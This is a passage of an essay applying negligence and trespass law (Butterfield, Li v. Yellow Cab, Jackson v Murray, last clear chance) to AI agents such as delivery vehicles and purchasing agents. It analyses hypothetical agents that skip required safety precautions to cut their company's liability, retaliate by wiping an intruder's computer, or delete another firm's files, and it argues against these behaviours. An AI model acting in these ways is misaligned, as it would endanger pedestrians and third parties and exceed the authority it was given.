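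An owner who uses cameras takes on another obligation. At least under the old rule, he can plead that he didn't know a trespasser was there, but he loses that excuse once his agent detects the trespasser. As long ago as *Ilott v Wilkes*, Judge Bayley said that if the owner of a fierce dog saw it running at an intruder, he would have to do everything he could to stop it, even if the intruder had ignored a warning notice. A company whose cameras show a man in the path of its automated forklifts is in much the same position.

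### Striking back at a computer intruder

The device rule concerns death and serious injury, so it applies to computer break-ins only by analogy, but it is a sensible place to start. An agent that finds an intruder in its company's network can close the connection, change the passwords, save the records and call the police, much as a building's owner can lock a door and keep the security footage.

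Wiping the intruder's computer is more like following a burglar home and smashing his furniture. The harm happens on equipment the company doesn't control, and laws against unauthorized computer access generally have no exception for victims who retaliate. If an employee can't lawfully break into that computer, having software do it doesn't make it lawful.

The attacking computer may also belong to someone else, because intruders often work through computers they have taken over. Suppose wiping the computer would prevent $10,000 of further losses but destroy data worth $50,000, and there is a 30% chance that it belongs to an innocent person. The expected harm to innocent people is then $15,000, so an agent should not wipe the computer even if it gives the intruder's losses no weight. The expected harm is far greater if the computer might belong to a hospital.

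### From private land to a public road

The lower duty to trespassers may partly reflect how rarely they are present, rather than a discount on harm to them. Imagine that the delivery company runs automated vehicles in a fenced depot, and slowing them down for a night costs $200. An intruder gets in one night a year, and vehicles at full speed have a one-in-1,000 chance of killing him that night. At $10 million per death, the expected harm on any night is about $27. Because this is less than $200, the company can leave its vehicles at full speed even if it gives the intruder's life full weight.

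If intruders come 20 nights a year, the expected harm rises to about $550 a night and the vehicles should slow down. If a camera shows an intruder there now, the expected harm is $10,000. The American exceptions for constant and known trespassers thus require care in roughly the cases where an impartial agent would take it. The Third Restatement's drafters seem to have noticed this connection, since Christie reports that they hoped a rule based on foreseeable harm would achieve the same goal as the traditional categories.

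The law still gives less weight to harm to flagrant trespassers, and in some states to harm to trespassers more generally. If the 20 intruders are all burglars, the Third Restatement would probably let the company keep its vehicles at full speed until it detects one. Even *Addie* forbade an owner to be indifferent to whether he injured a trespasser he had detected, and an agent that gave the trespasser's life a weight of zero would be indifferent. A small positive weight might not be legally reckless, but a company would struggle to explain to a jury why it had written one into its software.

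American courts came to require more care toward trespassers in an owner's active operations than in the condition of the land, such as a rotten floor. English law separated the two less clearly. In *Addie*, the lower duty applied even though the danger came from starting a machine, and in *Herrington* the House of Lords rejected a sharp distinction between operations and the condition of land. Still, judges worried mainly about the burden of making land safe for people the owner had not invited and might not be able to keep out.

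The delivery company can't claim that burden on a public road. It doesn't own the road, has no right to exclude pedestrians from it, and brings the danger there itself. In *Herrington*, Lord Reid contrasted drivers, who choose to deal with the public and must meet the ordinary standard of reasonable care, with landowners, who have a relationship forced on them by trespassers. The 1984 act's rules for trespassers likewise don't cover people using the highway, and the act doesn't reduce any duty that others owe them.

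The purchasing agent has no better claim to a landowner's privileges. The company it buys for and the suspected seller are both visitors to the online marketplace, and only the business that runs the site has the right to remove either of them.

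## Contributory and comparative negligence

On a public road, the delivery company owes pedestrians reasonable care and has none of a landowner's privileges. With few exceptions, courts require the same care around careless pedestrians as around careful ones, but award a careless victim less money afterward. Requiring less care around careless people would also save the company money, so software based only on what the company will have to pay can't distinguish the two approaches.

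### A pole across the road

Under *contributory negligence*, the older rule, a victim whose own carelessness helped cause the injury recovers nothing. Lawyers usually trace the rule to *Butterfield v. Forrester*, an English King's Bench case from 1809. Forrester, who was repairing his house, had put a pole across part of the road, leaving another way through. Butterfield was riding as fast as his horse could go and hit the pole, although there was enough light to see it from a hundred yards away. The trial judge told the jurors to find for Forrester if a careful rider could have avoided the pole, and they did.

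Lord Ellenborough, the chief justice, refused a new trial. To win, Butterfield had to show that Forrester was at fault for the obstruction and that he himself had taken ordinary care. Ellenborough did not suggest that Forrester could block the road because some people ride too fast. He also remarked that people may not purposely ride into someone who is on the wrong side of the road.

Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia still have the old rule, according to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a chart the law firm last updated in June 2026. A pedestrian there who is 1% at fault can lose the whole claim. North Carolina has other doctrines that soften the rule, as Crenshaw explains in *Fault Lines*. The best known such doctrine is last clear chance, which lets some careless victims recover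 damages if the defendant could still have prevented the harm.

The D.C. Council's *Contributory negligence limitation* makes an exception for pedestrians, who can recover damages from a driver who hits them unless they were more at fault than all the defendants combined. Indiana has abandoned contributory negligence for most lawsuits but keeps it for claims against government bodies. A pedestrian there who was slightly at fault could recover damages if a delivery company's driverless vehicle hit her, but not if a city's driverless bus did.

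### Reducing damages instead of refusing them

The *Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945* ended the bar in Great Britain. Under section 1, a victim's fault no longer defeats the claim. Instead, the court reduces the damages by whatever it considers "just and equitable" given the victim's share of responsibility for the damage. It must also record what the victim would have recovered if they had not been at fault, so the judgment still shows the full loss.

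The Supreme Court of California made a similar change in *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1975). Nga Li turned left across three lanes of Los Angeles traffic to reach a service station while a cab was dangerously close. The cab had gone through a yellow light at about 30 miles an hour, which was too fast for the conditions. The trial court found both drivers negligent, so Li got no damages.

The Supreme Court replaced the old rule with *comparative negligence*, which reduces a victim's damages in proportion to her share of the fault. It reasoned that if liability depends on fault, the extent of liability should depend on the extent of fault. It also noted that jurors often ignored the old rule and compromised on a smaller award.

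The court chose the *pure* form of comparative negligence, in which a victim recovers something even if she was mostly to blame. Under the *modified* form, she recovers nothing once her share of the fault reaches a threshold, usually 50% or 51%. A pedestrian who suffered a $100,000 loss and was 40% at fault recovers nothing under contributory negligence and $60,000 under either form of comparative negligence. If she was 60% at fault, she recovers $40,000 under the pure form and nothing under the modified form.

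Ten states generally use the pure form. Another ten bar victims from recovering damages if they were at least 50% at fault, and twenty-five bar them only if they were more than 50% at fault. South Dakota lets victims recover only if their negligence was slight, so a pedestrian who was 40% at fault would probably get nothing there.

People who favor a threshold say that someone who was mostly to blame shouldn't collect from someone who was less to blame. The Stanford law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom gives the opposing argument in The Wall Street Journal's *Comparative-Negligence Laws & Car-Accident Claims* (2026), which is that any strict threshold creates a "knife-edge problem." A victim who is 50.1% at fault gets nothing, while one who is 49.9% at fault may get a substantial sum. The California court rejected thresholds for much the same reason. It pointed to Wisconsin, where the threshold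 had led to many appeals over whether the plaintiff was as negligent as the defendant.

Legislatures have recently moved the other way. Florida switched from the pure form to the modified form for most negligence lawsuits in 2023, and Louisiana did the same for accidents from the start of 2026. In May 2026, New York adopted a threshold for certain lawsuits over motor vehicle injuries.

### Drivers must expect careless people

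None of these rules reduces the care a driver owes. In *Jackson v Murray* (UK Supreme Court, 2015), for example, every court that heard the case treated the driver as negligent even though the victim had been careless.

On a January evening in 2004, a school minibus stopped on an unlit Scottish road with a speed limit of 60 miles an hour. A thirteen-year-old girl got off, stepped out from behind the bus and ran across the road toward her family's farm. A car coming the other way at about 50 miles an hour hit and severely injured her. The driver could see the bus from at least 200 meters away but didn't slow down. He thought the risk of children running out was irrelevant to his driving because it was "not his fault."

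The trial judge, Lord Tyre, rejected that view. He found that the driver should have foreseen that somebody might try to cross, "however foolishly," and should have slowed to 40 miles an hour or less. Once the girl appeared, the driver couldn't have stopped in time. But at 40 instead of 50, he would have taken 1.12 seconds longer to cover the last 100 meters, enough time for her to get out of his way. He was negligent partly because of the speed he chose before he could see her. A discount on harm to rule-breakers would affect this kind of routine choice most.

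Lord Tyre also thought the girl had acted with "reckless folly," and he assigned her 90% of the responsibility. He still held that drivers must take reasonable care for the safety of people who might act that recklessly. If a victim's fault reduced the care owed to her, the driver would have owed this girl very little and would probably have won.

The American rules have the same structure. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, as the Supreme Court of California quotes it, contributory negligence bars recovery from a defendant "whose negligent conduct would otherwise make him liable." If the victim's carelessness made the defendant's conduct reasonable, the defendant would not be negligent and the rule would be unnecessary. The legal scholar Ariel Porat similarly assumes that courts set each party's standard of care knowing that the other party may be negligent.

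In the Hand formula, foreseeable carelessness raises P, the probability of harm. The chance that children will run out from behind a bus is therefore a reason to drive more slowly.

One exception is conduct by the victim that nobody could have foreseen, which adds nothing to P. Another is an agreement to release someone from a duty of care. The California court distinguished such an agreement, which reduces the duty itself, from unreasonably facing a danger that someone else negligently created, which reduces only the damages. Someone who joins a rough game of hockey may have accepted less care from the other players, but a jaywalker has made no such agreement with the delivery company.

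### Weighing a child's carelessness against a driver's

The first appeal court in *Jackson* cut the girl's share of responsibility from 90% to 70%. It noted that a thirteen-year-old doesn't necessarily have an adult's judgment or self-control, and that even adults find it hard to judge the speed of approaching headlights in poor light. It also thought Lord Tyre had given too little weight to the driver's conduct, and the girl had been negligent but not reckless.

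The Supreme Court cut her share again, to 50%, by three votes to two. Lord Reed, writing for the majority, compared how much each person's conduct had contributed to the damage and how blameworthy each had been. He found the driver had contributed at least as much as the girl and was at least as blameworthy, partly because a car at that speed is so dangerous. Lord Hodge agreed with these principles but dissented because he thought the first appeal court could reasonably have settled on 70%.

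Other British cases that the judges discussed follow a rough pattern:

- When a driver should easily have seen a ten-year-old crossing without taking proper care, the child's share was 20%.
- When a driver impaired by alcohol hit a woman who was walking down the middle of a well-lit road, her share was 40%.
- When a pedestrian stepped directly in front of a car that was traveling at a reasonable speed, the pedestrian's share was 70%.

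These percentages don't measure how much a victim's injury matters. Lord Reed pointed out that "fault" has two meanings here. The driver had broken a duty he owed the girl, whereas the girl had failed to look after her own interests. Lord Reed concluded that there was no demonstrably correct way to divide responsibility between them, and that courts could only do it roughly. A designer who used such percentages to set the weight w would be treating a rough division of the damages as a measure of how much care the driver owed.

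### Full compensation for pedestrians in France

In France, carelessness usually doesn't reduce an injured pedestrian's compensation for bodily injury. Under the Badinter law of July 5, 1985, pedestrians lose that compensation only if their fault was inexcusable and was the sole cause of the accident. French courts interpret "inexcusable" narrowly, to mean a deliberate and exceptionally serious act that exposes the person to an obvious danger for no good reason. Simply crossing against a light is not normally enough.

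The law goes further for people under 16 or over 70 and for people with severe disabilities, who lose their compensation only if they deliberately sought the injury. The girl in *Jackson* would have received full compensation. A driver's fault can still reduce or eliminate his compensation, and a pedestrian's fault can still reduce what he gets for damaged property.

The Badinter law is evidence that a country can hold people responsible for careless driving without making careless pedestrians pay for part of their own injuries. It doesn't settle how carefully people should drive, because French pedestrians don't have to prove that the driver was negligent.

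### When damages fall short of the harm

Courts usually make a negligent person pay for the same harm they considered when deciding how much care that person owed. Porat (2011), in *Misalignments in Tort Law*, calls this the *alignment principle*. In his example, a $7 precaution would prevent $10 of expected harm to a neighbor's property. Someone who must pay for all the harm will take the precaution, because $7 is less than $10. If courts made him pay for only half, his expected liability would be $5, and he would save money by being negligent. (The dollar signs are added here for clarity.)

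Partial liability is enough to motivate a precaution that costs much less than the harm it prevents. If the precaution cost $2, an expected liability of $5 would still make it worthwhile. Porat argues that only full liability gives people a reason to take every precaution the law requires, including those that cost nearly as much as the harm they prevent.

Comparative negligence departs from this principle. Porat imagines that 90% of potential victims are careful and face an expected harm of $10, while 10% are careless and face $20. The average is $11, so the law requires any precaution that removes the whole risk for less than $11. If courts assign careless victims 40% of the fault, the injurer's expected liability falls to $10.20, and he would save money by skipping a required precaution that costs $10.50.

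That gap is small because most victims are careful. At the illegal crossing, everyone the vehicle might hit is breaking a rule, so the gap could be much larger.

Comparative negligence can still give everyone the right incentives under ideal conditions, as Porat acknowledges. If courts set the right standards and people know and follow them, a driver can expect pedestrians to be careful and will have to pay in full if his own negligence injures one. But this argument doesn't apply when a company already knows that some people cross carelessly.

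Damages fall short of harm for other reasons too. Courts require the same care in rich and poor neighborhoods, but they award more for lost income when a high earner is injured. A vehicle that minimized the damages its owner pays might therefore drive faster in the poor neighborhood. In most US jurisdictions, damages for a wrongful death don't cover the victim's lost enjoyment of life. Victims may also get nothing when causation is hard to prove. For example, an honest seller might not be able to show that a purchasing agent's false report, rather than someone else's complaint, led the marketplace to freeze the account.

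If a careless act raises one risk and lowers another, courts consider both when deciding whether it was negligent, but they don't reduce the damages to reflect the risk it lowered. Porat thinks this makes people somewhat too cautious.

Geistfeld (2011), in *The Principle of Misalignment*, defends these mismatches, arguing that misalignment is the governing principle of tort law. If the law valued harm equally when setting the duty and when awarding damages, people could in effect choose to comply by paying damages. The philosopher Jules Coleman, in *Mistakes, Misunderstandings, and Misalignments* (2012), doubts that Porat's account helps anyone understand tort law. Still, a company that runs a million trips has to decide whether its software should respond to the duty or to the damages.

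### A vehicle that prices its liability

The cost-minimizing agent described earlier doesn't slow down at the illegal crossing if courts cut a careless pedestrian's damages by 90%. It may slow down if the cut is smaller or the rule is different. The table shows the expected damages if the vehicle doesn't slow down, assuming courts value a death at $10 million before reducing the award for the victim's fault.

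| Pedestrian's share of the fault | Pure comparative negligence | Modified form (more than 50% barred) | Contributory negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| 40% | $6 | $6 | $0 |
| 60% | $4 | $0 | $0 |
| 90% | $1 | $0 | $0 |

The law requires the vehicle to slow down in all of these cases, but the agent does so only when the figure is above the $2 cost. If pedestrians are 40% at fault, it still slows down under either form of comparative negligence. Under contributory negligence, it doesn't slow down if the pedestrian is at all at fault.

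The agent's behavior can also change when the law changes but the danger doesn't. If pedestrians at a crossing in Louisiana were 60% at fault, the company's expected damages would have fallen from $4 on the last day of 2025 to zero the next day, and the agent would have stopped slowing down there.

Even the result at 40% fault depends on courts awarding the full value of a life. If a typical award for a death were $3 million before any reduction for fault, the expected damages would be $3 for a blameless pedestrian and $1.80 for one who was 40% at fault. The agent, which had seemed safe in this case, would then drive on.

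The agent also has to predict how judges will divide fault, and judges disagree about this. If it used Lord Tyre's 90% from *Jackson*, the expected damages would be $1 and it would drive on. If it used the first appeal court's 70% or the Supreme Court's 50%, the expected damages would be $3 or $5 and it would slow down. But all three courts treated the driver as negligent, so an agent that followed the duty wouldn't need to predict the percentage.

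A more sophisticated agent would consider that juries sometimes award punitive damages for reprehensible conduct. In states where negligent victims normally can't recover damages, the victim's negligence is also traditionally no defense to willful misconduct. A company that knowingly programmed its vehicles to skip required precautions could face both problems. These risks might persuade the agent to slow down, but only if it expected the victim's lawyers to find out how it made its decisions.

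### Where jurors put a machine's blame

Jurors may be even less predictable when an AI system is involved. For *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues recruited 199 people in the United States as mock jurors in an online experiment. Each read two of four stories about unintended harm involving generative AI. In one story, scammers used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping, and in another, an AI system deleted a business's data.

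Participants in the experiment first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the person who used it and the system itself. They then learned that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and they divided the fault again among the other three. Finally, they learned the legal rules for converting their percentages into money, and could change their answers while a calculator showed the consequences.

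Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both stories, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one story. When they had to reassign that fault, they often gave some of it to the victim or the user, which Nguyen and colleagues call *blame leakage*. This happened in 27% or 73% of the cases in which a participant had blamed the system, depending on where the system's share should have gone.

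Suppose a juror assigns 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. One view is that the company should take on the system's whole share, much as an employer answers for an employee, which would bring the company's share to 55%. Any significant net increase for the victim and user then counts as leakage. Under this definition, leakage occurred in 71 of 97 cases (73%).

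But the juror might scale up the remaining shares in proportion, to about 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user. If leakage means only an increase beyond that, it happened in 26 of 95 cases, or 27%. This count excludes two cases in which the participant had blamed the AI system for everything, leaving no other shares to scale up.

Three participants started with the shares in this example. One gave the system's 15 points to the company, and another scaled up the other parties' shares in proportion. The third raised the victim's share from 10% to 25%. Under pure comparative negligence, that increase would reduce the victim's recovery on a $100,000 loss by $15,000.

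Both percentages include cases where only the user received the extra blame. The victim received some of it in 40 of the 97 cases under the broader standard and 13 of the 95 under the narrower one.

Knowing the legal consequences changed little. After learning about a rule with an all-or-nothing threshold, participants moved a fault share across it in only 10 of 258 cases, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. One participant lowered a victim's share from 50% to 49%, which was enough to save the victim's claim, while giving essentially the same explanation as before. The California court's account of compromises in jury rooms would suggest that jurors bend the rules more than this. But the participants decided alone, whereas real jurors deliberate, and none of the stories involved a vehicle or a jaywalker.

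If real jurors behave similarly, a company may pay less when jurors see its vehicle as an independent actor. California's AB 316 bars companies that develop, modify or use AI from relying on the system's autonomy as a standalone defense (Yao, 2026, *Acting with AI*). But a judge who enforces that law can't easily stop jurors from shifting the machine's share of the blame to the victim without saying so.

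### Building an agent to meet the duty

An agent that meets the duty of care weighs the burden of a precaution against all the harm it would prevent, including harm to people who are likely to be careless. At the illegal crossing, it slows down regardless of what share of the damages its company would pay.

Posner's and Weinrib's theories of negligence both support this design. An agent that skips the precaution spends too little on safety by Posner's standard. Under Weinrib's theory, reducing the damages doesn't make the company's conduct toward the pedestrian any more careful.

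The strongest reason for a company to treat liability as a cost is that companies are supposed to respond to financial incentives, and lawmakers can strengthen those incentives if they are too weak. Porat notes that criminal or administrative penalties could make up for the damages that comparative negligence removes. Until such penalties make up the difference, the company would be using a known gap in the incentives to justify conduct that the law already forbids.

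The company can still use liability estimates to buy insurance or settle claims. It can also let its agent minimize costs among the options that meet the duty, such as by taking the cheaper of two equally safe routes. But it shouldn't treat a required precaution as optional because the expected payment is lower.

Ordinary tests may not reveal which kind of agent a company has built, because both kinds slow down for blameless pedestrians, and often for those who are 40% at fault. A better test is to simulate the same crossing on both sides of the Pennsylvania-Maryland border. If pedestrians are 40% at fault, the company's expected damages drop from $6 in Pennsylvania to zero in Maryland, but the danger stays the same. An agent that drives faster in Maryland is therefore basing its speed on the company's liability.

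## Last clear chance: the duty of whoever can still prevent the harm

Applied strictly, contributory negligence would let a driver pay nothing for carelessly running over a drunk man asleep in the road, because the man was careless too. Judges avoided that result with the doctrine of *last clear chance*, which lets a careless victim recover if the defendant had the final opportunity to avoid the harm. Most courts have since dropped the doctrine, but automated vehicles will often face the situation it addresses, in which someone has already made a mistake and the vehicle can still stop.

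### A donkey and a railway car

The doctrine is usually traced to an English case from 1842. According to the law report that Whitney reproduces in *Davies v. Mann*, Davies tied his donkey's front feet together and left it to graze on a public highway. Mann's wagon came down a slight slope at "a smartish pace," with its driver some distance behind the three horses, and killed the donkey. The jury awarded Davies 40 shillings.

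Mann's lawyer asked for a new trial, arguing that leaving the donkey there was illegal and that Davies could not claim for an injury that would never have happened without his own unlawful act. The judges refused. Baron Parke said that even if the donkey had no right to be there, the driver had to go at a pace likely to prevent harm. Otherwise a man could justify driving over goods left on the road, or "even over a man lying asleep there." Parke's reason concerns how people should drive as well as who should pay, so it still matters in places that have dropped the doctrine.

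The Privy Council expanded the doctrine in *British Columbia Electric Railway Company, Limited v. Loach* (1915, reported 1916), a Canadian appeal. Benjamin Sands went onto a level crossing without looking properly, and a railway car killed him. According to Casemine's *Ultimate Negligence Overriding Contributory Negligence*, the jury found Sands negligent, but the company was still liable because the car was going too fast and had a defective brake, so its driver couldn't stop in time.

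The driver did not literally have a last chance to save Sands. In *Alford v. Magee* (1952), the High Court of Australia observed that *Loach* fits the doctrine only through a "constructive last opportunity," meaning a chance the defendant would have had if he had been careful earlier. Without that extension, a railway could have improved its legal position by neglecting its brakes.

### Helpless and inattentive victims

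American courts developed many versions of the doctrine, which the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* reduced to two rules. *Latta v. Caulfield* (1978), a decision of the New Jersey Superior Court's Appellate Division, quotes both in full.

Section 479 covers a *helpless* victim, who can no longer avoid the harm by taking reasonable care. He can recover if the defendant knew of his situation and had reason to realize the danger, or would have discovered it if properly vigilant. Section 480 covers an *inattentive* victim, who could still save himself if he paid attention. He can recover only if the defendant actually knew of his situation and had reason to realize that he wasn't paying attention. Under both sections, the defendant must then have negligently failed to use an opportunity to avoid the harm.

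| Victim | Driver saw the victim in time | Driver should have seen the victim but didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Helpless | Recovers | Recovers |
| Inattentive | Recovers if the driver had reason to realize the victim was inattentive | Recovers nothing |

In *Latta*, a fight among 20 to 25 young people had spilled onto Martha Latta's porch, and she was crossing the street after dark to get help from a police car. James Caulfield, driving at eight to ten miles an hour, hit her. He testified that he first saw her at the moment of impact. The trial judge told the jurors that they could hold Caulfield solely responsible if he would have seen her in time by keeping a proper lookout, and they found for Latta.

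The appeal court ordered a new trial because that instruction ignored what Latta could have done. If she was helpless, she could win if Caulfield should have seen her, but if she was merely inattentive, she could win only if he had actually seen her before he hit her.

A dirty windshield could have the same effect. In *Zeni v. Anderson* (1976), a car hit Eleanor Zeni, a nurse walking to work along a snowy path in the roadway with her back to traffic. A witness said the car's windshield was so clouded that he doubted the people inside could see out. The Michigan Supreme Court upheld her $30,000 award and adopted the two Restatement sections for future cases. Under section 480, a driver in a similar case could cite the clouded windshield as evidence that she didn't know the pedestrian was there.

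Zeni may also have broken a law requiring pedestrians to use a sidewalk where there was one. The Michigan Supreme Court held that breaking such a law creates only a presumption of negligence, which a good excuse can rebut. A security officer had testified that in winter, walking in the road was safer than using the sidewalk.

### Why the later wrongdoer paid for everything

Judges first explained the doctrine as a matter of causation. If the driver's carelessness was the "proximate cause" of an accident, they treated the victim's earlier carelessness as background, not as a cause. The High Court of Australia drew on the jurist John Salmond to show why this explanation is wrong. If two careless drivers collide and injure a passenger, each driver's own carelessness defeats his claim against the other under contributory negligence, but it doesn't defeat the passenger's claim. The same carelessness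 can't be a cause of the collision in one lawsuit and not in another.

The court thought the better explanation was that the two parties are sometimes in such different positions that it would be unfair to treat the victim as the author of his own harm. The defendant may have had a chance to avoid the accident that the victim lacked, or may have been "master of the situation" and chosen to run a risk. The court expected this to be true of many accidents in which cars hit pedestrians, but of few collisions between two fast vehicles. In *Alford*, a car and a motorcycle collided within two or three seconds of the driver seeing the motorcycle, and neither party had any real advantage.

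Having the last chance doesn't always make someone more blameworthy, though. A driver who glances at a road sign for a second may be less at fault than the person who walked into the road drunk. Yet the doctrine made the driver pay for the whole loss, even if the victim was 40% at fault.

In *Loss Apportionment in Negligence Cases*, Philbrick criticized the last clear chance doctrine for "merely shifting the entire loss from plaintiff to defendant," although he conceded that it at least put the loss on the party who was more at fault. Salmond popularized the "last opportunity" test in a 1907 textbook, but by 1919 he had concluded that no satisfactory rule could make one of two careless people bear all the liability.

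Comparative negligence removed the main reason for the doctrine. As MacIntyre argues in *Last Clear Chance After Thirty Years Under the Apportionment Statutes*, courts invented it to escape the harshness of contributory negligence, and laws that divide the loss do this better. Keeping both would give some careless victims full damages under a system meant to reduce their damages. A court can instead assign the defendant more of the fault because he had a later chance to prevent the harm. California's Supreme Court abolished the doctrine when it adopted comparative negligence in *Li v. Yellow Cab*.

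Some businesses also wanted the change. Brown and Yhard (2013) describe in *The harshness and injustice of the common law rule* how Canadian railways and streetcar companies often lost lawsuits to careless victims. In 1914, for example, the Supreme Court of Canada held a streetcar company liable for hitting a man who crossed with his head down, because the driver should have realized the man might step onto the tracks. Corporate lawyers promoted laws that divided the loss, which helped companies avoid paying all of it.

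The doctrine survives mainly where contributory negligence does, as in North Carolina, Virginia, Maryland and Alabama, but also in a few places that divide damages between the parties. Defense lawyers in Georgia were still arguing about it in 2018. *The Last Hurrah for Last Clear Chance*, which they wrote that year, describes a case in which a driver hit a man leaving a liquor store after dark. The store's owner had refused to sell the man wine because he seemed drunk. An appeal court ordered a new trial because the judge had told the jury about last clear chance although there was no evidence that the driver "saw and knew of" the man's danger.

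*Avoiding Last Clear Chance* counted only two common-law provinces in Canada that had abolished the doctrine by statute, and some others had passed laws to keep it. That count is old, since the paper refers to "both territories" and Canada has had three since 1999.

### When only the machine can stop

A machine that reacts faster than a person will more often have the last chance to prevent harm. Suppose a vehicle is traveling at 13.4 meters per second (30 miles an hour) and can brake at 7 meters per second squared. Once the brakes are on, it needs about 13 meters to stop (13.4² ÷ 14). If a machine is driving and takes half a second to react, the vehicle travels about 7 meters before braking and stops in about 20. If a human is driving and takes 1.5 seconds, it travels about 20 meters before braking and stops in about 33.

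If someone steps out 25 meters ahead, the machine stops about 5 meters short of the person, while the human driver hits them at about 24 miles an hour. These figures are illustrative, and real ones depend on the tires, road surface, sensors and driver.

The table gives approximate stopping distances at other speeds, using the same assumptions.

| Speed | Machine (0.5-second delay) | Human (1.5-second delay) |
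|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 10 meters | 19 meters |
| 30 mph | 20 meters | 33 meters |
| 40 mph | 32 meters | 50 meters |

Some accidents happen too suddenly for either a human driver or a machine to prevent. The Arizona Court of Appeals (1980) cited an Idaho case in which the danger became apparent only six or seven tenths of a second before the crash, too late for a last clear chance. At 30 miles an hour, a vehicle covers about 9 meters in that time, and even a machine would barely have started to brake.

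When the machine can stop and the person in front of it can't get away, the doctrine supports giving full weight to harm to that person. Their earlier mistake doesn't reduce the care the defendant owes them or the damages. In that situation, even an agent that minimized its company's liability in Maryland would have to count the whole loss.

Baron Parke's remark about goods left on the highway applies to software too. Suppose an agent clearing a shared server finds files that another company stored there against the rules. Deleting them would cost that company $20,000, while moving them would cost the agent's principal $5. The company shouldn't have put the files there, but the agent has found them and can easily avoid destroying them.

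### The incentive not to detect people

Section 480 gives a company a reason to build vehicles that notice less. Suppose a fleet in a state with contributory negligence hits ten inattentive pedestrians a year because its sensors miss them, and each injury causes a $1 million loss. The company didn't know about any of the ten, so section 480 doesn't help the pedestrians and the company pays nothing.

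Now suppose better sensors would detect all ten in time, and the vehicles would stop for nine but injure the tenth because of a braking fault that the company should have fixed. If courts treat what a vehicle detects as something its company knows, the better sensors would reduce injuries by 90% but raise the company's liability from zero to $1 million, on top of what the sensors cost.

It is unclear when a machine "knows" something. Uber's test vehicle in Tempe, for example, detected the woman it killed but never classified her as a pedestrian. A court applying section 480 would have to decide whether detecting her counted as knowledge. If the court required a correct classification, a company could avoid having knowledge by making its software slow to classify what it detects.

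Section 479 reduces this problem for helpless victims by treating a defendant who should have discovered them like one who did. In a 1981 Tennessee case, the plaintiffs had won $12,218.85 at trial over a man's death. The Court of Appeals said they clearly could not recover under section 480, so the award depended on whether the man had been helpless. Missouri once applied a broader "humanitarian doctrine," which also protected inattentive people whom a driver should have seen.

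But how much "should have known" demands depends on how good a lookout the law requires. If courts ask what a careful human driver would have seen, a company could switch off a sensor that detects things farther away than people can see and still meet the standard. To prevent that, courts would have to ask what a careful company would have installed, which brings back the Hand formula. Suppose a better sensor costs $300 per vehicle each year and prevents $1,000 of expected harm to people who cross illegally. A company that gives this harm full weight would buy the sensor, but one that gives it a weight of 0.1 would value the benefit at $100 and wouldn't buy it. So "should have known" removes the incentive only if the company gives full weight to harm to rule-breakers when it chooses its sensors.

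Comparative negligence also helps, because a victim's claim no longer depends on what the driver actually knew. If each pedestrian in the fleet example were 40% at fault, and a court found the company negligent for using such poor sensors, the company would owe $6 million for the ten injuries. With better sensors, it would owe $600,000 for one injury. A victim would still have to prove that a better system would have detected him in time, which may be difficult without the vehicle's records.

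### Before the danger, and when someone else is in the way

The last clear chance doctrine doesn't settle whether the delivery vehicle should spend $2 to slow down at the illegal crossing, because nobody is in danger yet. But that choice often determines whether the vehicle will later have a chance to avoid hitting someone. At 40 miles an hour, even the machine can't stop for a person 25 meters ahead, and it hits them at about 22 miles an hour.

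Under *Loach*, a company cannot escape liability just because its own excessive speed made stopping impossible. But a court must first decide that the speed was excessive, and that depends on how much weight to give harm to people who cross illegally. The doctrine can also work against them because, as Brown and Yhard note, a victim who could have avoided the consequences of the defendant's negligence loses. A pedestrian who sees a speeding van and steps out anyway may have had the last chance to prevent the harm.

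An older Australian case supports taking precautions for people the driver can't see. A woman crossed a railway behind one train, and another coming the other way hit her. Its driver couldn't have seen her in time, and she could still have stopped when it was too late for him to brake. Even so, the High Court of Australia held in 1904 that a jury could find for her, because he hadn't sounded his whistle and hearing it might have made her stop. In *Alford*, the court used this case to show that asking who had the last opportunity to prevent the harm is not always the right test.

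The doctrine also helps little when saving a rule-breaker endangers someone else. Suppose braking hard would lower a jaywalker's risk of death by one in 100 but raise the risk to a motorcyclist behind the vehicle by one in 500. At $10 million per death, braking prevents $100,000 of expected harm and causes $20,000, so an impartial agent brakes. An agent that gives the jaywalker a weight of 0.1 values the reduction in his risk at only $10,000, less than the $20,000 of harm to the motorcyclist, so it doesn't brake. This is one of the few cases where a moderate discount changes what a vehicle does after it has detected someone.

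Sections 479 and 480 require only reasonable care, so a court could consider the danger to the motorcyclist, but neither section specifies how to compare the two people. The discount may not give a clear answer either. If the motorcyclist was following too closely, he was also breaking a rule, and braking is still the better choice if harm to each person gets a weight of 0.1.

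## Whether an agent may assume that others obey the rules

Nobody could drive through a town without relying on other people to obey the rules. A delivery vehicle traveling at ordinary speeds relies on nearly everyone at the curb to stay there. If it had to be able to stop for anyone who might step off the curb two meters ahead, it could go no faster than about 6 miles an hour, even with a machine's half-second reactions, and pedestrians could easily exploit it.

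Relying on obedience is a judgment about probability rather than a discount on harm to rule-breakers, but it can have the same effect as an extreme discount. An agent that assumes nobody will break a rule sets the probability P in the Hand formula to zero for every accident that only a violation can cause. P times L is then zero, just as it would be if the agent gave rule-breakers no weight. The two agents act differently once a rule-breaker is visibly in the road, because the agent that only assumed obedience now has evidence against its assumption and brakes, while the agent that gives rule-breakers no weight does not.

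Assuming that others obey the rules can also endanger people who have broken none. If a vehicle enters an intersection on a green light without checking for cross traffic, a driver who runs the red light may kill the vehicle's passenger. A software agent that leaves customers' records on an unprotected server, assuming no one will read them because doing so is illegal, puts those customers at risk.

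### Must people plan around others' wrongdoing?

Hurd (2002), in *Is It Wrong to Do Right When Others Do Wrong?*, argues that many doctrines of American tort law depend on the thesis that people are negligent if they don't change their conduct to reduce the harm that others' foreseeable wrongdoing will cause. For example, in *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court held that a landlord had to take reasonable steps to protect tenants from foreseeable attacks in the building's hallways. Similarly, the driver in *Jackson v Murray* should have slowed down in case a child crossed foolishly.

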